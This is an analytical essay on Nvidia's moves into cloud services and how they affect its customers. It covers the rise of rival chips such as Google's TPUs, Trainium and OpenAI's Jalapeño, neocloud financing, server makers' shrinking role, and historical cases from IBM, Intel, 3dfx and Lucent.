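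If the cloud takes q units, the vendor profits most by renting out (80 − c − q)/2 units itself. The cloud expects this competition, so at a chip price of w it orders 60 + c/2 − w units. For example, if c is 45 and the chip price is 60, it orders 22.5 units. The vendor earns more from selling chips to the cloud than from its own inefficient rental business, so it cuts the price to get a larger order. Its most profitable price is 60 − c/6, at which the cloud orders 2c/3 units.

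| Vendor's extra cost per unit | Chip price | Price to users | Cloud's units | Vendor's units | Cloud's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor doesn't rent | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| 45 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 30 | 2.5 | 450 | 981 |
| 30 | 55 | 65 | 20 | 15 | 200 | 925 |
| 15 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 50 | 1,131 |

With an extra cost of 45, everyone gains. The cloud pays less for each chip and rents out enough more of them to make up for the lower rental price. But when the vendor does rent out chips, the cloud gains only if the extra cost is between about 42 and 48. A vendor with a small extra cost takes most of the cloud's business.

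The model partly fits AI clouds, since Nvidia has the power to set prices and the cloud companies were better than Nvidia at running a cloud. But the model has a single reseller, while real clouds compete with one another. That competition has already removed some of the markup, leaving less for Nvidia's entry to correct.

Scarcity is a bigger problem for the theory. In the example where the cloud gains, the two companies rent out 32.5 units between them instead of 20. If the vendor can make only 20, every chip it puts in its own cloud is one the other cloud can't have, and the vendor has no reason to cut its price. Nvidia's results fit this case better. Its gross margin rose from about 57% in the fiscal year before it launched DGX Cloud to about 73% in the next, which is hard to reconcile with price cuts meant to reassure customers.

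The example also assumes that the cloud has no other source of chips. Suppose it could earn 300 by designing its own. It would stay with the vendor while it earned 400, but leave if competition from the vendor cut its profit to 50. The vendor would then lose its chip sales to that cloud and face a competitor with cheaper chips, so the 1,131 in the last row could be a large overestimate. Arya and Mittendorf, in *Competing with the Gloves On*, advise suppliers in this position to compete less aggressively with their own wholesale customers. Nvidia, whose largest customers can all design chips, has done roughly that since it stopped promoting DGX Cloud.

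### Google becomes a chip vendor

Google has gone further than any other customer towards becoming a rival. It began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and started renting them out through its cloud in 2018. For years, anyone who wanted a TPU had to use Google's cloud. Google now sells them as hardware too, but still keeps most for itself, according to Ghoshal's July article *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026).

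Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Like Nvidia, Google sells them complete systems that include the network, compilers and other software. These sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of Google Cloud's revenue, which doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter, but Google doesn't say how much they brought in. Kurian had claimed in September that the TPU business was twice the size of the nearest rival hyperscaler's AI chip business (ServerNews, 2026, *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*). In November Google added two new systems, including one for regulated companies that isolates data while the chip is using it, but didn't announce prices or launch dates (Rijo, 2026, *Google's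 AI chip business nears 100 customers*).

The most important buyers of Google's TPUs also buy a great deal from Nvidia. Meta now uses TPUs to serve models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. It runs the models through a version of the SGLang engine that works directly with PyTorch, so most don't have to be rewritten for JAX. Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud. They will arrive in 2027, making Oracle the first hyperscaler other than Google to rent them out, though the companies have not disclosed the price or capacity (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*).

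Google also puts TPUs in other companies' data centres by guaranteeing leases. In August 2025 it guaranteed payments by Fluidstack, a neocloud, to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was building AI data centres. The guarantee soon grew to $3.2 billion, and Google received the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. In September it backed another $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to a second miner, Cipher. Augment Pulse described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which other investors would fund a new company to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. It found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

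Anthropic is by far the largest known outside user of Google's TPUs. Parekh's *AI* (2026) added up the Google-related commitments in the prospectus Anthropic published in October and got a total of about $400 billion, half of everything Anthropic had then committed to spend on computing. The total consists of $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems supplied through Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips; $114.5 billion for Google's cloud; and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU computing from 2028 to 2031. The prospectus doesn't show how much of the cloud spending is for TPUs, so some of it may be for other things.

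Spread evenly over five years, the Broadcom leases alone come to $32 billion a year, equal to 13% of Nvidia's current sales to hyperscalers. Nvidia hasn't lost that much, since the rent includes interest and Anthropic probably couldn't have got as many Nvidia chips anyway. Anthropic is also still increasing its use of Nvidia's chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports deals worth up to $120.5 billion to use SpaceX's GPUs through 2029. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027 and that Broadcom's will exceed 70% by the end of the decade.

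Google's success means it now sells chips to its competitors, a problem Nvidia knows well. Oracle competes with Google in cloud computing, Meta in advertising, and Anthropic and OpenAI in AI models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that would help them compete with it, according to Forlini. Customers have less reason to worry about this with a chip vendor that has no large cloud or leading paid model. Nvidia's retreat from DGX Cloud may therefore help Nvidia more now than it did in 2025, although its growing family of open models weakens that advantage.

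### The other chip designers

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and announced Trainium, its chip for training AI models, in 2020. In February 2026 it said it had installed 1.4 million of the second version, Trainium2. Each can do about two-thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so in theory they match roughly 900,000 H100s. Anthropic has agreed to use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to InterCapital. OpenAI promised to use 2 gigawatts when Amazon invested in it in February.

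Amazon rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, but since December 2025 it has also offered to install and run Trainium machines in customers' own data centres. A contract with Anthropic gives Amazon some certainty of demand for its chips. According to an amended prospectus, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, even if it uses less computing than planned (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

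Microsoft and Meta mainly use their chips themselves. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026 and installed it first in Iowa. The chip runs OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Microsoft claims it delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company was already using, but hasn't said how many it has installed. Meta's first chips chose which posts and advertisements people see, a huge and fairly predictable task that didn't need a general-purpose GPU. In March 2026, Meta announced plans for four generations of its MTIA chip in about two years, with more emphasis on running large AI models.

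OpenAI has designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. The two companies announced in October 2025 that they would install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips by the end of 2029. According to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026), OpenAI claimed this August that Jalapeño ran some open models 1.5 times as fast as competing chips, and Oracle plans to put the chip in its data centres. The Information reported in October that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. Parekh points out that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead work on adapting its best models to TPUs, for both training and inference.

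| Company | Chip | Known since | Main users in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | 2016, in use since 2015 | Google, Anthropic, Meta and about 100 cloud customers |
| Amazon | Trainium | 2020 | Amazon, Anthropic and, under its new contract, OpenAI |
| Meta | MTIA | 2023, designed from 2020 | Meta |
| Microsoft | Maia | 2023, reportedly begun in 2019 | Microsoft, including for OpenAI's models |
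| OpenAI | Jalapeño | 2025 | OpenAI |

So far, customers have added these chips without cutting their Nvidia purchases. Hyperscalers spent 71% more with Nvidia in the October quarter than a year earlier, according to Tunguz (2026), *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. While computing power is scarce, both TPUs and GPUs are worth having. The competition will become clearer when a hyperscaler has enough of both and must decide which order to cut.

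### Would they have done it anyway?

By the time Nvidia launched DGX Cloud in 2023, Google had been using TPUs for years, Amazon was renting out Trainium, and Meta and Microsoft had been working on their own chips since 2019 or 2020. None of these projects can have started as a response to Nvidia's cloud service.

Nvidia's profit margin is enough to explain most of these chip projects. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 and a hyperscaler can get a chip that does the same work for $15,000, including the fee of a design partner such as Broadcom. The hyperscaler saves $25,000 per chip, so if designing the chip and writing its software costs $1 billion, the project pays for itself after 40,000 chips. Amazon has installed 35 times that many Trainium2s. Even a chip that did only half as much work as the GPU would save the hyperscaler $10,000 per GPU replaced.

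All of these companies have sped up their chip projects since 2023, but it is harder to say why. Nvidia was moving into their business, but AI computing was also becoming their largest expense and GPUs were scarce. Scarcity seems a likelier reason than resentment of Nvidia's move. Oracle is a useful comparison because it hosted DGX Cloud from the start and has no AI chip of its own. It turned to TPUs more than a year after Nvidia had largely stopped looking for outside customers for DGX Cloud, when Oracle couldn't get enough computing for OpenAI and its other tenants.

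Nvidia's strategy may have encouraged the sale of TPUs outside Google's cloud more than any other change. In 2025 Google approached several neoclouds about hosting TPUs, and Fluidstack agreed. Nvidia had helped build the neocloud sector, which gave Google somewhere to put its chips and lenders who already knew how to finance such projects.

Nvidia has also responded to its customers' chips. Parekh recalls that OpenAI began renting TPUs from Google in mid-2025 and that Nvidia soon offered OpenAI a large new deal. By August 2026, when Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's Ohio lease, OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, according to a statement by Huang that Parekh cites. The report that OpenAI would buy TPUs came two months later, so Nvidia's money may have won a very large order but didn't stop OpenAI from turning to other suppliers.

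Using several kinds of chip also makes a lab harder to overcharge. Anthropic says it runs each task on the best-suited chip among Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and it has since added AMD's. Forlini reports that the software that distributes this work took years to build. Anthropic can now move work to whichever supplier offers better terms, within the limits of its contracts. This flexibility matters more to Nvidia's future prices than whether Anthropic ever finishes its own chip.

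### Why neoclouds stay

Neoclouds don't design chips, so they look like safer customers. Tunguz argues that giving them less financial help weakens Nvidia's defence against the hyperscalers' chips. Customers other than hyperscalers saw their share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fall from 45.3% in the July quarter to 44.1% in the October quarter. Their purchases still grew by 18% between the two quarters, compared with 23% for the hyperscalers, so it's too early to call this a retreat. Tunguz also says that neoclouds and leading labs build no competing chips, which is no longer true of OpenAI.

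Early access to new GPUs is one of the main things Nvidia can offer a neocloud. By November, Nvidia was shipping its new Vera Rubin racks to five clouds: the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, and those of Google, Microsoft and Oracle (secwatch.observer). If a new GPU rents for $3 an hour more than an old one during the six months before most competitors have it, it earns an extra $13,000, or $131 million across 10,000 GPUs. Early access also attracts customers who might otherwise never consider a small cloud company, some of whom stay.

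In return, neoclouds depend heavily on a single supplier. CoreWeave said in its 2025 prospectus that all the GPUs in its data centres came from Nvidia. If one product is delayed, a neocloud could be left paying rent on an empty building, with no easy substitute for the missing chips. A hyperscaler facing the same delay could use more of its own chips or sell other cloud services for a while.

Research on retailers suggests how neoclouds might react if Nvidia competed with them directly. The American Marketing Association (2024) describes a study of retailers whose suppliers had started selling directly to customers. Specialist shops felt more threatened than general stores because the supplier was competing for their main business, but they also found it harder to drop the supplier's brand. A good relationship did little to stop retailers from leaving unless it was especially strong. By that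 reasoning, a neocloud would object more than Amazon to a revived DGX Cloud but be less able to respond.

Neoclouds can still buy chips from other vendors. Crusoe and Vultr offer both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, TensorWave has built its business around AMD, and Fluidstack runs TPUs. Nvidia's published agreements with neoclouds don't appear to forbid this, apart from site-specific deals such as the one in Ohio. But the engineers at a neocloud that switches would have to learn another system, and other vendors' chips are harder to rent out and resell. The neocloud may also have to pay more to borrow, because Nvidia's guarantees to rent unused machines cover only Nvidia equipment.

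For most neoclouds, a rival chip has to come with financing and a customer. Google can provide both, as it did for Fluidstack, and AMD has begun to. Few neoclouds would risk filling a building with unfamiliar chips just because they cost less.

### Less for server makers to do

Dell, Supermicro and their Taiwanese competitors face a different problem from the cloud companies, because Nvidia now leaves them less to design. In older servers, Nvidia supplied the GPU board and the server maker designed much of the rest, including the main circuit board, cooling, power supply and case. A server maker could therefore compete by releasing a server earlier or making it run cooler. In an NVL72 rack, Nvidia specifies most of these parts because the 72 GPUs have to work as one machine.

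With Vera Rubin, the server makers have even less to design. Analysts at the investment bank J.P. Morgan wrote in late 2025 that Nvidia would supply finished compute trays, the drawers that hold the processors, memory and cooling. Tom's Hardware reported that such a tray accounts for about 90% of a server's cost. The server makers would still assemble and test the rack, connect its power and liquid cooling, install it and repair it, but they could no longer do much to make the computer inside better than a competitor's.

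Supermicro's results show how little server makers can earn from this business. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $12.7 billion a year later, but its gross margin fell from 11.8% to 6.3%, so gross profit grew only from about $670 million to $800 million. The finished trays in Vera Rubin racks can't have caused the fall in margin, because those racks hadn't shipped yet. One customer accounted for about 63% of Supermicro's revenue in the later quarter, and a buyer that large can demand a low price, especially when every supplier's rack is nearly the same.

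Dell has more ways to make money from an AI rack because it can also sell storage, maintenance and financing. Its salespeople already deal with thousands of companies. In February 2026 it forecast about $50 billion of AI server revenue for the year, roughly twice the previous year's. A standard design may help Dell in some ways, since a bank that buys one rack at a time cares more about who will fix it than about who designed the circuit board.

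Neither company is likely to avoid this by changing suppliers. Google sells TPUs as complete systems, and Amazon designs its own servers around Trainium. AMD is less of a threat to server makers because it sold the factories it acquired with ZT Systems, but its Helios design also fixes much of the rack in advance. As long as AI computers depend on dozens of processors working together, chip designers will have good technical reasons to take over more of the server maker's job.

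### Who gets the scarce chips?

When a product is in short supply, the seller can reward or punish customers without changing its price. Nvidia says it doesn't do this. Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tries to allocate chips fairly, and that there is no point in sending them to a data centre that isn't ready to use them. After announcing its OpenAI investment plan in September 2025, Nvidia said it would treat every customer as a priority "with or without any equity stake".

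The accusations mostly come from competitors. Jonathan Ross, then Groq's chief executive, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia might delay their orders if they were seen meeting Groq. Scott Herkelman, a former AMD executive, claimed that Nvidia did hold back shipments and had learned not to put such threats in writing. Both men had reason to think badly of Nvidia, and neither identified a specific order that Nvidia had delayed for this reason. Customers' fear could still affect what they buy, even if Nvidia has never punished anyone.

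A few documents show that customers can influence who gets Nvidia's chips first. In 2024 CNBC published details of internal Nvidia emails about Elon Musk's companies. According to a memo from December 2023, Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to the social network X. The emails show Musk moving chips between two of his own companies, so they aren't evidence that Nvidia favours customers it is close to. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, has also described a dinner at which he and Musk begged Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to take more of their money. This suggests that access to Huang mattered, or at least that Ellison and Musk thought it did.

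The record of who received new products first is more informative but still hard to interpret. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, was the first cloud to make the 72-GPU Blackwell racks generally available, in early 2025. It also builds its data centres closely around Nvidia's designs, so it could probably install the racks faster than a company with its own network and server standards. Amazon, which uses its own networking equipment, is not on the list of clouds to which Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin by November. That could reflect a lower priority, a later order or more engineering work. Public records can't settle these questions because they leave out private deals, a gap that Cen and colleagues warn about in their own map of the industry. An investigator looking for favouritism would need to compare when each customer ordered its chips, was ready for them and received them.

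Google's place on the Vera Rubin list is the best public evidence that Nvidia doesn't systematically punish customers that sell or use rival chips. Google sells the most successful alternative to Nvidia's chips and was signing up some of Nvidia's largest customers that autumn, yet it was among the first to get the new racks. But Google is one of the few buyers whose loss would seriously hurt Nvidia, so its treatment is a poor guide to how Nvidia would treat a small neocloud that filled its next data center with TPUs.

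## What happened when earlier hardware makers did the same?

In the early 1950s IBM owned more than 90% of the tabulating machines in the United States. These machines sorted punched cards and added up the numbers on them. IBM also ran service bureaus, which did payroll and accounts for companies without their own machines. Independent bureaus offered the same service but depended on IBM for their equipment, much as a neocloud now depends on Nvidia.

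### IBM's service bureaus

The US Justice Department sued IBM in 1952 and at first wanted it to give up its service bureaus. Under the consent decree that settled the case in 1956, IBM could keep them but had to put them in a separate company, the Service Bureau Corporation. This company had to charge prices that covered its costs and could get IBM machines only on the terms open to other bureaus. It could not use the IBM name or employ anyone to sell IBM's machines. IBM also had to give independent bureaus the same manuals it gave the Service Bureau Corporation.

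The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995) gives two original reasons for these rules. IBM could have subsidised its bureaus until independents could not compete, and it could have used them to win over future computer buyers before other manufacturers reached them. Vendors of unfamiliar AI chips now run token services for much the same reason as the second, to win over future buyers of their hardware.

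Independent bureaus did well under the decree. One, the payroll company ADP, rented an IBM computer in 1961 and became far larger than most of IBM's other customers. The decree may have helped, but demand for computing was growing so fast that many bureaus would probably have prospered without it.

Control Data, a competing computer maker, sued IBM in 1968. In the 1973 settlement, IBM transferred the Service Bureau Corporation to Control Data and promised to stay out of that business for six years. According to Reason's *IBM* (1974), Control Data expected much higher profits from the corporation because the decree's restrictions did not apply to Control Data.

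IBM returned to computer services in 1982, and by 1995 its subsidiary was the second-largest provider. IBM complained that the decree had made it charge this subsidiary over $200 million extra for hardware and software in 1994, though the government could not confirm the figure. The money stayed within IBM, so IBM lost only if the subsidiary raised its prices and lost business as a result. The decree had thus preserved the double markup described earlier, even though one company owned both businesses. The government agreed to drop the service-bureau rules because IBM no longer dominated any computer service.

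IBM also used to include software, training and engineering help in the price of its machines, so independent software companies had to compete with products that customers thought of as free. In June 1969, five months after the Justice Department sued it again, IBM announced separate prices for most of these products and services and cut its hardware prices by 3%. It still included its operating system in the price of the machine, as Nvidia does with CUDA and its chips.

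IBM's service bureaus competed with only a small part of its market, because its biggest customers were banks, insurers and government departments that used computers for their own work. Nvidia lacks this advantage because the hyperscalers buy many of their chips to rent out. The decree also required IBM to treat competing bureaus fairly, so its experience is a poor guide to what happens when a supplier is free to favour itself.

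### Intel moves onto the motherboard

Intel's processors needed a motherboard and a chipset, the chips that connect a processor to memory and other parts. In the early 1990s, PC makers bought chipsets from several companies, and the larger PC makers designed their own motherboards. Intel worried that this would delay sales of its Pentium processor, released in 1993, so it began selling chipsets and finished motherboards in large numbers. Small PC makers could then offer Pentium machines almost as soon as their larger competitors.

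This hurt Compaq, the largest PC maker, whose engineers had often beaten smaller companies to market. Its chief executive, Eckhard Pfeiffer, publicly criticised Intel in 1994, and Compaq bought some processors from AMD. But AMD had nothing to match the Pentium until 1996, so Compaq could not leave Intel without giving up its best machines. The two companies had reconciled by early 1996.

Intel soon led the market for chipsets, and most independent makers declined or sold themselves to larger companies. Intel later moved many of the chipset's functions into the processor. In 2013 it announced it would stop making desktop motherboards. By then, Taiwanese companies were supplying a wide variety of them cheaply.

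Dell and Supermicro are in much the same position today as Compaq was then, because Nvidia sells finished compute trays and so does design work that used to set server makers apart. The comparison fits the hyperscalers less well, because Google and Amazon already make replacements for some of Nvidia's chips, while Compaq could not design a processor to replace Intel's.

Intel had less success when it moved into software. Its Native Signal Processing software would have let the main processor handle sound, video and modem signals, which usually needed separate chips. This would have given people a reason to buy faster processors. But the software worked beneath Windows and gave programmers a new set of commands that Intel controlled. Microsoft, which was about to release Windows 95, urged PC makers not to install it, and Intel abandoned most of the project in 1995. A federal judge found in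 1999 that Intel had given in after Microsoft threatened to withhold Windows support for Intel's next processors.

Intel had the skill to write the software, but it needed the cooperation of a company as powerful as itself. Nvidia faces no such company, because although PyTorch is as widely used in AI as Windows was on PCs, it is open source, and its developers cannot credibly threaten to stop supporting Nvidia's chips.

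### How Intel reassured its partners

Intel also depended on hundreds of smaller companies whose products made its processors worth buying. In *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, Gawer and Henderson (2007) examined how Intel kept these companies investing when it could enter their markets at any time. Their evidence comes mostly from dozens of interviews with Intel managers, and some at outside companies.

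Economists call the danger to these smaller companies a squeeze. Suppose a start-up develops a video card that costs 10 to make and that PC users value at 60. It sells the card for 60 and uses the profit of 50 to recover its development costs. Intel then releases an equally good card for 10. The start-up has to match that price and never recovers its development costs. Intel makes nothing on cards, but because users now pay 50 less for one, it can charge up to 50 more for the processor. A start-up that expects this won't develop the card, and then Intel loses too, because users have one less reason to buy a new PC.

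Gawer and Henderson found that Intel's managers took this problem seriously because they did not believe the company had the skills to enter every market itself. Intel mainly entered markets for products that connect the processor to the rest of the machine, such as chipsets and motherboards, where it could get a new technical standard into use quickly. Elsewhere, it tended to leave a market to others if it had no particular skill there.

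Intel used its organisational structure to make this restraint more believable. A research group, the Intel Architecture Labs, developed standards such as the USB connector and let other companies use them royalty-free. Intel judged the group by how much demand it created for processors, so the group had little reason to compete with the companies it was helping. Divisions that sold complementary products usually had to make their own profit. A manager whose bonus depends on profits from video cards won't want to sell them at cost to help the processor division.

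Interviews with a company's managers probably make its restraint look more sincere than it was. Intel could also have reorganised at any time. Its restraint also had limits. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Intel of withholding technical information from three customers, including Compaq, that had tried to enforce patents against Intel or its other customers. Intel settled the next year without admitting that it had broken the law.

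Like Intel's Architecture Labs, Nvidia gives away software that other companies build on. But unlike Intel, it does not seem to require its models or serving software to pay for themselves. By Gawer and Henderson's reasoning, this should worry companies that host or sell models, because Nvidia can keep losing money on competing products as long as its chip sales grow.

### Hardware makers open data centres

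Intel also tried running other companies' websites. It launched Intel Online Services in September 1999 with a data centre in Santa Clara, California, and a smaller development centre in Folsom, in the same state (Intel, 1999). PC prices were falling, and the Los Angeles Times (1999) cited a forecast that web-hosting sales would rise from about $1.5 billion that year to $12 billion in 2003. In April 2000 Intel opened a third centre, in Virginia, which had room for 10,000 servers and would cost up to $130 million when fully equipped (Intel, 2000).

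Intel planned to have ten data centres running by 2000 but fell far short, according to CRN's *Intel Shutting Down Web Hosting Business*. In June 2002 Intel (2002) announced that it would close its web hosting service over the next year and take a charge of about $100 million, less than 0.5% of its annual revenue. It blamed market trends and its financial forecasts for the industry. An executive at NetLedger, a software company that had taken part in Intel's hosting programme, disagreed in CRN's *Intel Folds Hosting Business*, saying that his company's business was growing quickly and that hosting had little to do with making chips.

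Both explanations are plausible. The dot-com crash had ruined many of the expected customers, and Exodus, a leading hosting company, had gone bankrupt in 2001. But Intel's expertise in processor design also gave it little advantage in hosting websites. Other hosting companies probably had little effect on the outcome, since most bought servers from companies such as Dell and Compaq and had no orders with Intel to cancel.

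Three other hardware makers later opened public clouds. Sun Microsystems, which sold servers and workstations, began renting out computing in 2006 at $1 per processor per hour, shortly before Amazon opened its own service to the public. Sun attracted few customers. It announced a more ambitious cloud in 2009, but Oracle bought the company in January 2010 and cancelled the project before it fully opened.

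HP, then one of the two largest server makers, launched a public cloud in 2012. Its cloud chief, Bill Hilf, told *The New York Times* in 2015 that it made no sense to compete head-on with the biggest providers, and HP shut the service in January 2016. Cisco, which supplied network equipment to telephone companies and data centres, said in 2014 that it would spend $1 billion over two years on a cloud called Intercloud, partly in data centres run by partners such as the Australian telephone company Telstra. It closed the service in March 2017.

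There is little evidence that any of these companies lost important hardware orders because it ran a cloud. The main problem for Sun, HP and Cisco was that they attracted too few users. Amazon kept cutting its prices and adding services, and a customer who could rent ordinary servers from Amazon had no particular reason to rent them from a company that also made them. Selling through partners, as Cisco did, avoided some conflicts but did not bring in enough users.

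Nvidia had more to offer than Intel or HP when it launched DGX Cloud, because it controlled the supply of a scarce chip. Its position was otherwise weaker than theirs, because it rented its data centres from the companies it was trying to compete with.

### Graphics cards

Several makers of graphics chips tried similar integration within two years of one another, with different results. In 1998 most of them sold their chips to board makers, which added memory and other parts and sold the finished cards to PC makers and gamers. Glaskowsky (1999) reviewed that year in *Intel Stakes 3D Claim, But ATI Takes Lead*, written for the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*.

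Intel released a graphics chip, the 740, and soon began selling its own cards based on it. Board makers decided they could not compete with Intel on cards that used Intel's chip, so they bought more chips from other companies. Intel stopped selling cards within months. By the end of the year the price of the 740 had fallen from about $25 to less than $10, although Glaskowsky blamed the drop mainly on the chip's poor performance in games.

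ATI also made both chips and cards, but it was the most successful company in the industry. It sold 24.5 million chips in 1998, about a third of the market, and made a profit of $136 million. Card makers had no reason to feel betrayed, because ATI did not supply them with chips. It sold chips separately only for use on motherboards, which it didn't make. Glaskowsky concluded that a chip company has to choose, within each part of the market, between selling cards and selling chips to card makers.

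3dfx's Voodoo chips were the favourite of PC gamers, but the company sold no cards of its own. In December 1998 it agreed to buy STB Systems, a board maker with a factory in Mexico, for shares that were worth $179 million by the following April. STB was Nvidia's largest customer and had supplied more than 30% of Nvidia's revenue that year. 3dfx and STB argued in 3Dfx Interactive's *Notice of Special Meeting of Shareholders* (1999) that designing the chip, software and card together would bring products to market faster. They also expected a more consistent brand, steadier prices and fewer customers to support.

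3dfx lost customers when it merged with a board maker and began selling its own cards. The merger made it a competitor of Diamond and Creative, two board makers that had provided $117.5 million, or 58%, of its revenue in 1998. 3dfx told them it would not sell them any new chips, and its next product, the Voodoo3, would appear only on its own cards (CNNMoney (1998)). Diamond had another supplier, as it already sold cards with Nvidia's chips, according to GameSpot. In March 1999 Diamond refused to pay about $3.9 million that it owed 3dfx, saying that 3dfx owed it rebates. 3dfx suspected that the refusal was related to the merger.

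The merger closed in May 1999. The results below come from 3dfx Interactive's *Form 10-K* (2001), with gross margins calculated from its figures.

| Year ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | $202.6 million | 41% | $21.7 million profit |
| January 2000 | $360.5 million | 20% | $63.3 million loss |
| January 2001 | $233.1 million | −4% | $340.5 million loss |

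3dfx's revenue rose at first because a finished card sells for much more than a chip. But its chip sales fell from 5.2 million in 1998 to 3.3 million in 1999, while Nvidia's rose from 6.4 million to 16.6 million, according to figures that Glaskowsky and Microprocessor Report (2000) took from the same research firm. Nvidia had lost its largest customer to 3dfx, but Diamond and Creative needed another supplier, and Nvidia did not compete with them.

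In September 2000 the board of 3dfx decided that the company could not go on making both chips and cards, but by then it was too late. Sales in the quarter to October were 63% lower than a year earlier (The Register (2000)). In December 3dfx agreed to sell its main assets to Nvidia and close down. The price included $70 million in cash, of which Nvidia lent 3dfx $15 million in December and paid the rest when the sale closed in April 2001. Nvidia also promised up to a million of its own shares if 3dfx met certain conditions, as set out in 3dfx Interactive's *Form 8-K* (2001).

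Buying STB was one of several causes. In its annual report, 3dfx also blamed late products, weak demand, high research costs and debt, and said that losing customers had made these problems worse. If the Voodoo3's successor had arrived on time and beaten Nvidia's GeForce, many gamers would have bought it on a 3dfx card. But Diamond and Creative had shared the burden of a weak product before the merger, and afterwards 3dfx had a factory to keep busy and unsold cards to pay for.

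S3, another large chip maker, bought Diamond in 1999 and fared little better. It left the graphics business the following year and went bankrupt in 2003.

Nvidia's customers cannot leave as easily as 3dfx's did. 3dfx supplied only about 7% of the graphics chips sold in 1998, and a board maker could switch to another chip with its next card. Moving a large AI service off Nvidia's chips takes far more work. Nvidia also kept selling new chips to cloud companies when it offered DGX Cloud, whereas 3dfx refused to sell its new chips to its old customers.

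Nvidia has since competed with its own board makers by selling gaming cards under its own name. In 2022 EVGA, one of its best-known partners in North America, stopped making graphics cards rather than switch to AMD's chips, even though the cards had brought in most of its revenue. EVGA complained of thin profits, late information about prices and competition from Nvidia's own cards. Its exit did not visibly hurt Nvidia's sales.

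### Lucent lends to its customers

Lucent, once part of AT&T, made equipment for telephone networks. After Congress opened local telephone markets to more competition in 1996, dozens of new companies wanted to build networks but had little money. To win their orders, Lucent lent them the money to buy its equipment or guaranteed their loans from others. By September 2000 it had promised up to $8.1 billion of such support, equal to about 24% of its revenue for the year.

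Some of the new telephone companies borrowed more than they could hope to repay. When investors stopped funding the new companies in 2000 and 2001, the companies stopped ordering equipment and defaulted on their loans at the same time. Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion over the next two years to cover customers who might not pay. Its revenue fell from about $34 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and it lost about $16 billion in 2001 alone. The bad loans therefore did less harm than the lost orders combined with the cost of closing factories and writing down the value of companies it had bought.

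Lucent's dealings with its customer Winstar show how financing can distort sales. Lucent had agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, and Winstar still owed Lucent hundreds of millions when it went bankrupt in April 2001. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report the sales sooner. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million it had received from Winstar shortly before the bankruptcy.

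Nvidia's guarantees of $118 billion also equal about a quarter of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate, but they are less than half its annual profit at that rate, while Lucent's commitments were more than six times its profit for fiscal 2000. Customers are also short of AI chips today, whereas the telephone companies had built far more capacity than anyone was using. Idle equipment would be a worse problem for Nvidia's partners, though, because a GPU that sits idle for four years loses most of its value, while much of the unused optical fibre laid in the 1990s was eventually used.

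### What smaller companies do under threat

*Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) measures how much companies change their behaviour because they fear their supplier, which case histories can't show. It studies developers of Android apps, who depend on Google's operating system and sometimes find that Google has released an app like theirs.

Wen and Zhu looked for times when Android developers faced a greater threat of competition from Google but Google had not yet acted. They used Apple's releases to identify these times. Google released Android equivalents of 84% of the 31 types of app or feature that Apple introduced on the iPhone between 2007 and 2015, usually after Apple did. An Android developer who saw Apple add a flashlight to the iPhone therefore had good reason to expect one from Google. Wen and Zhu examined three such events, involving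 flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to a single app. They compared changes in the behaviour of threatened developers with changes among unaffected developers in the same categories over the same period.

| Response to the threat | Typical developers | Developers of popular apps |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation on threatened apps | Down 5.1% | Up 7.8% |
| Prices of threatened apps | Up 1.8% | Not given separately |
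| Work on other apps | Updates up 4%, new apps up 3% to 10% | Innovation up 15% |

Typical developers seem to have made as much money as they could from the threatened app while moving their effort elsewhere. Developers with popular apps worked harder on them. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, because a developer with many users might hope to survive Google's arrival or be bought by Google. They left open whether users gained or lost overall, since many of the threatened apps, such as flashlight apps, did much the same thing, and having fewer of them may not hurt users much.

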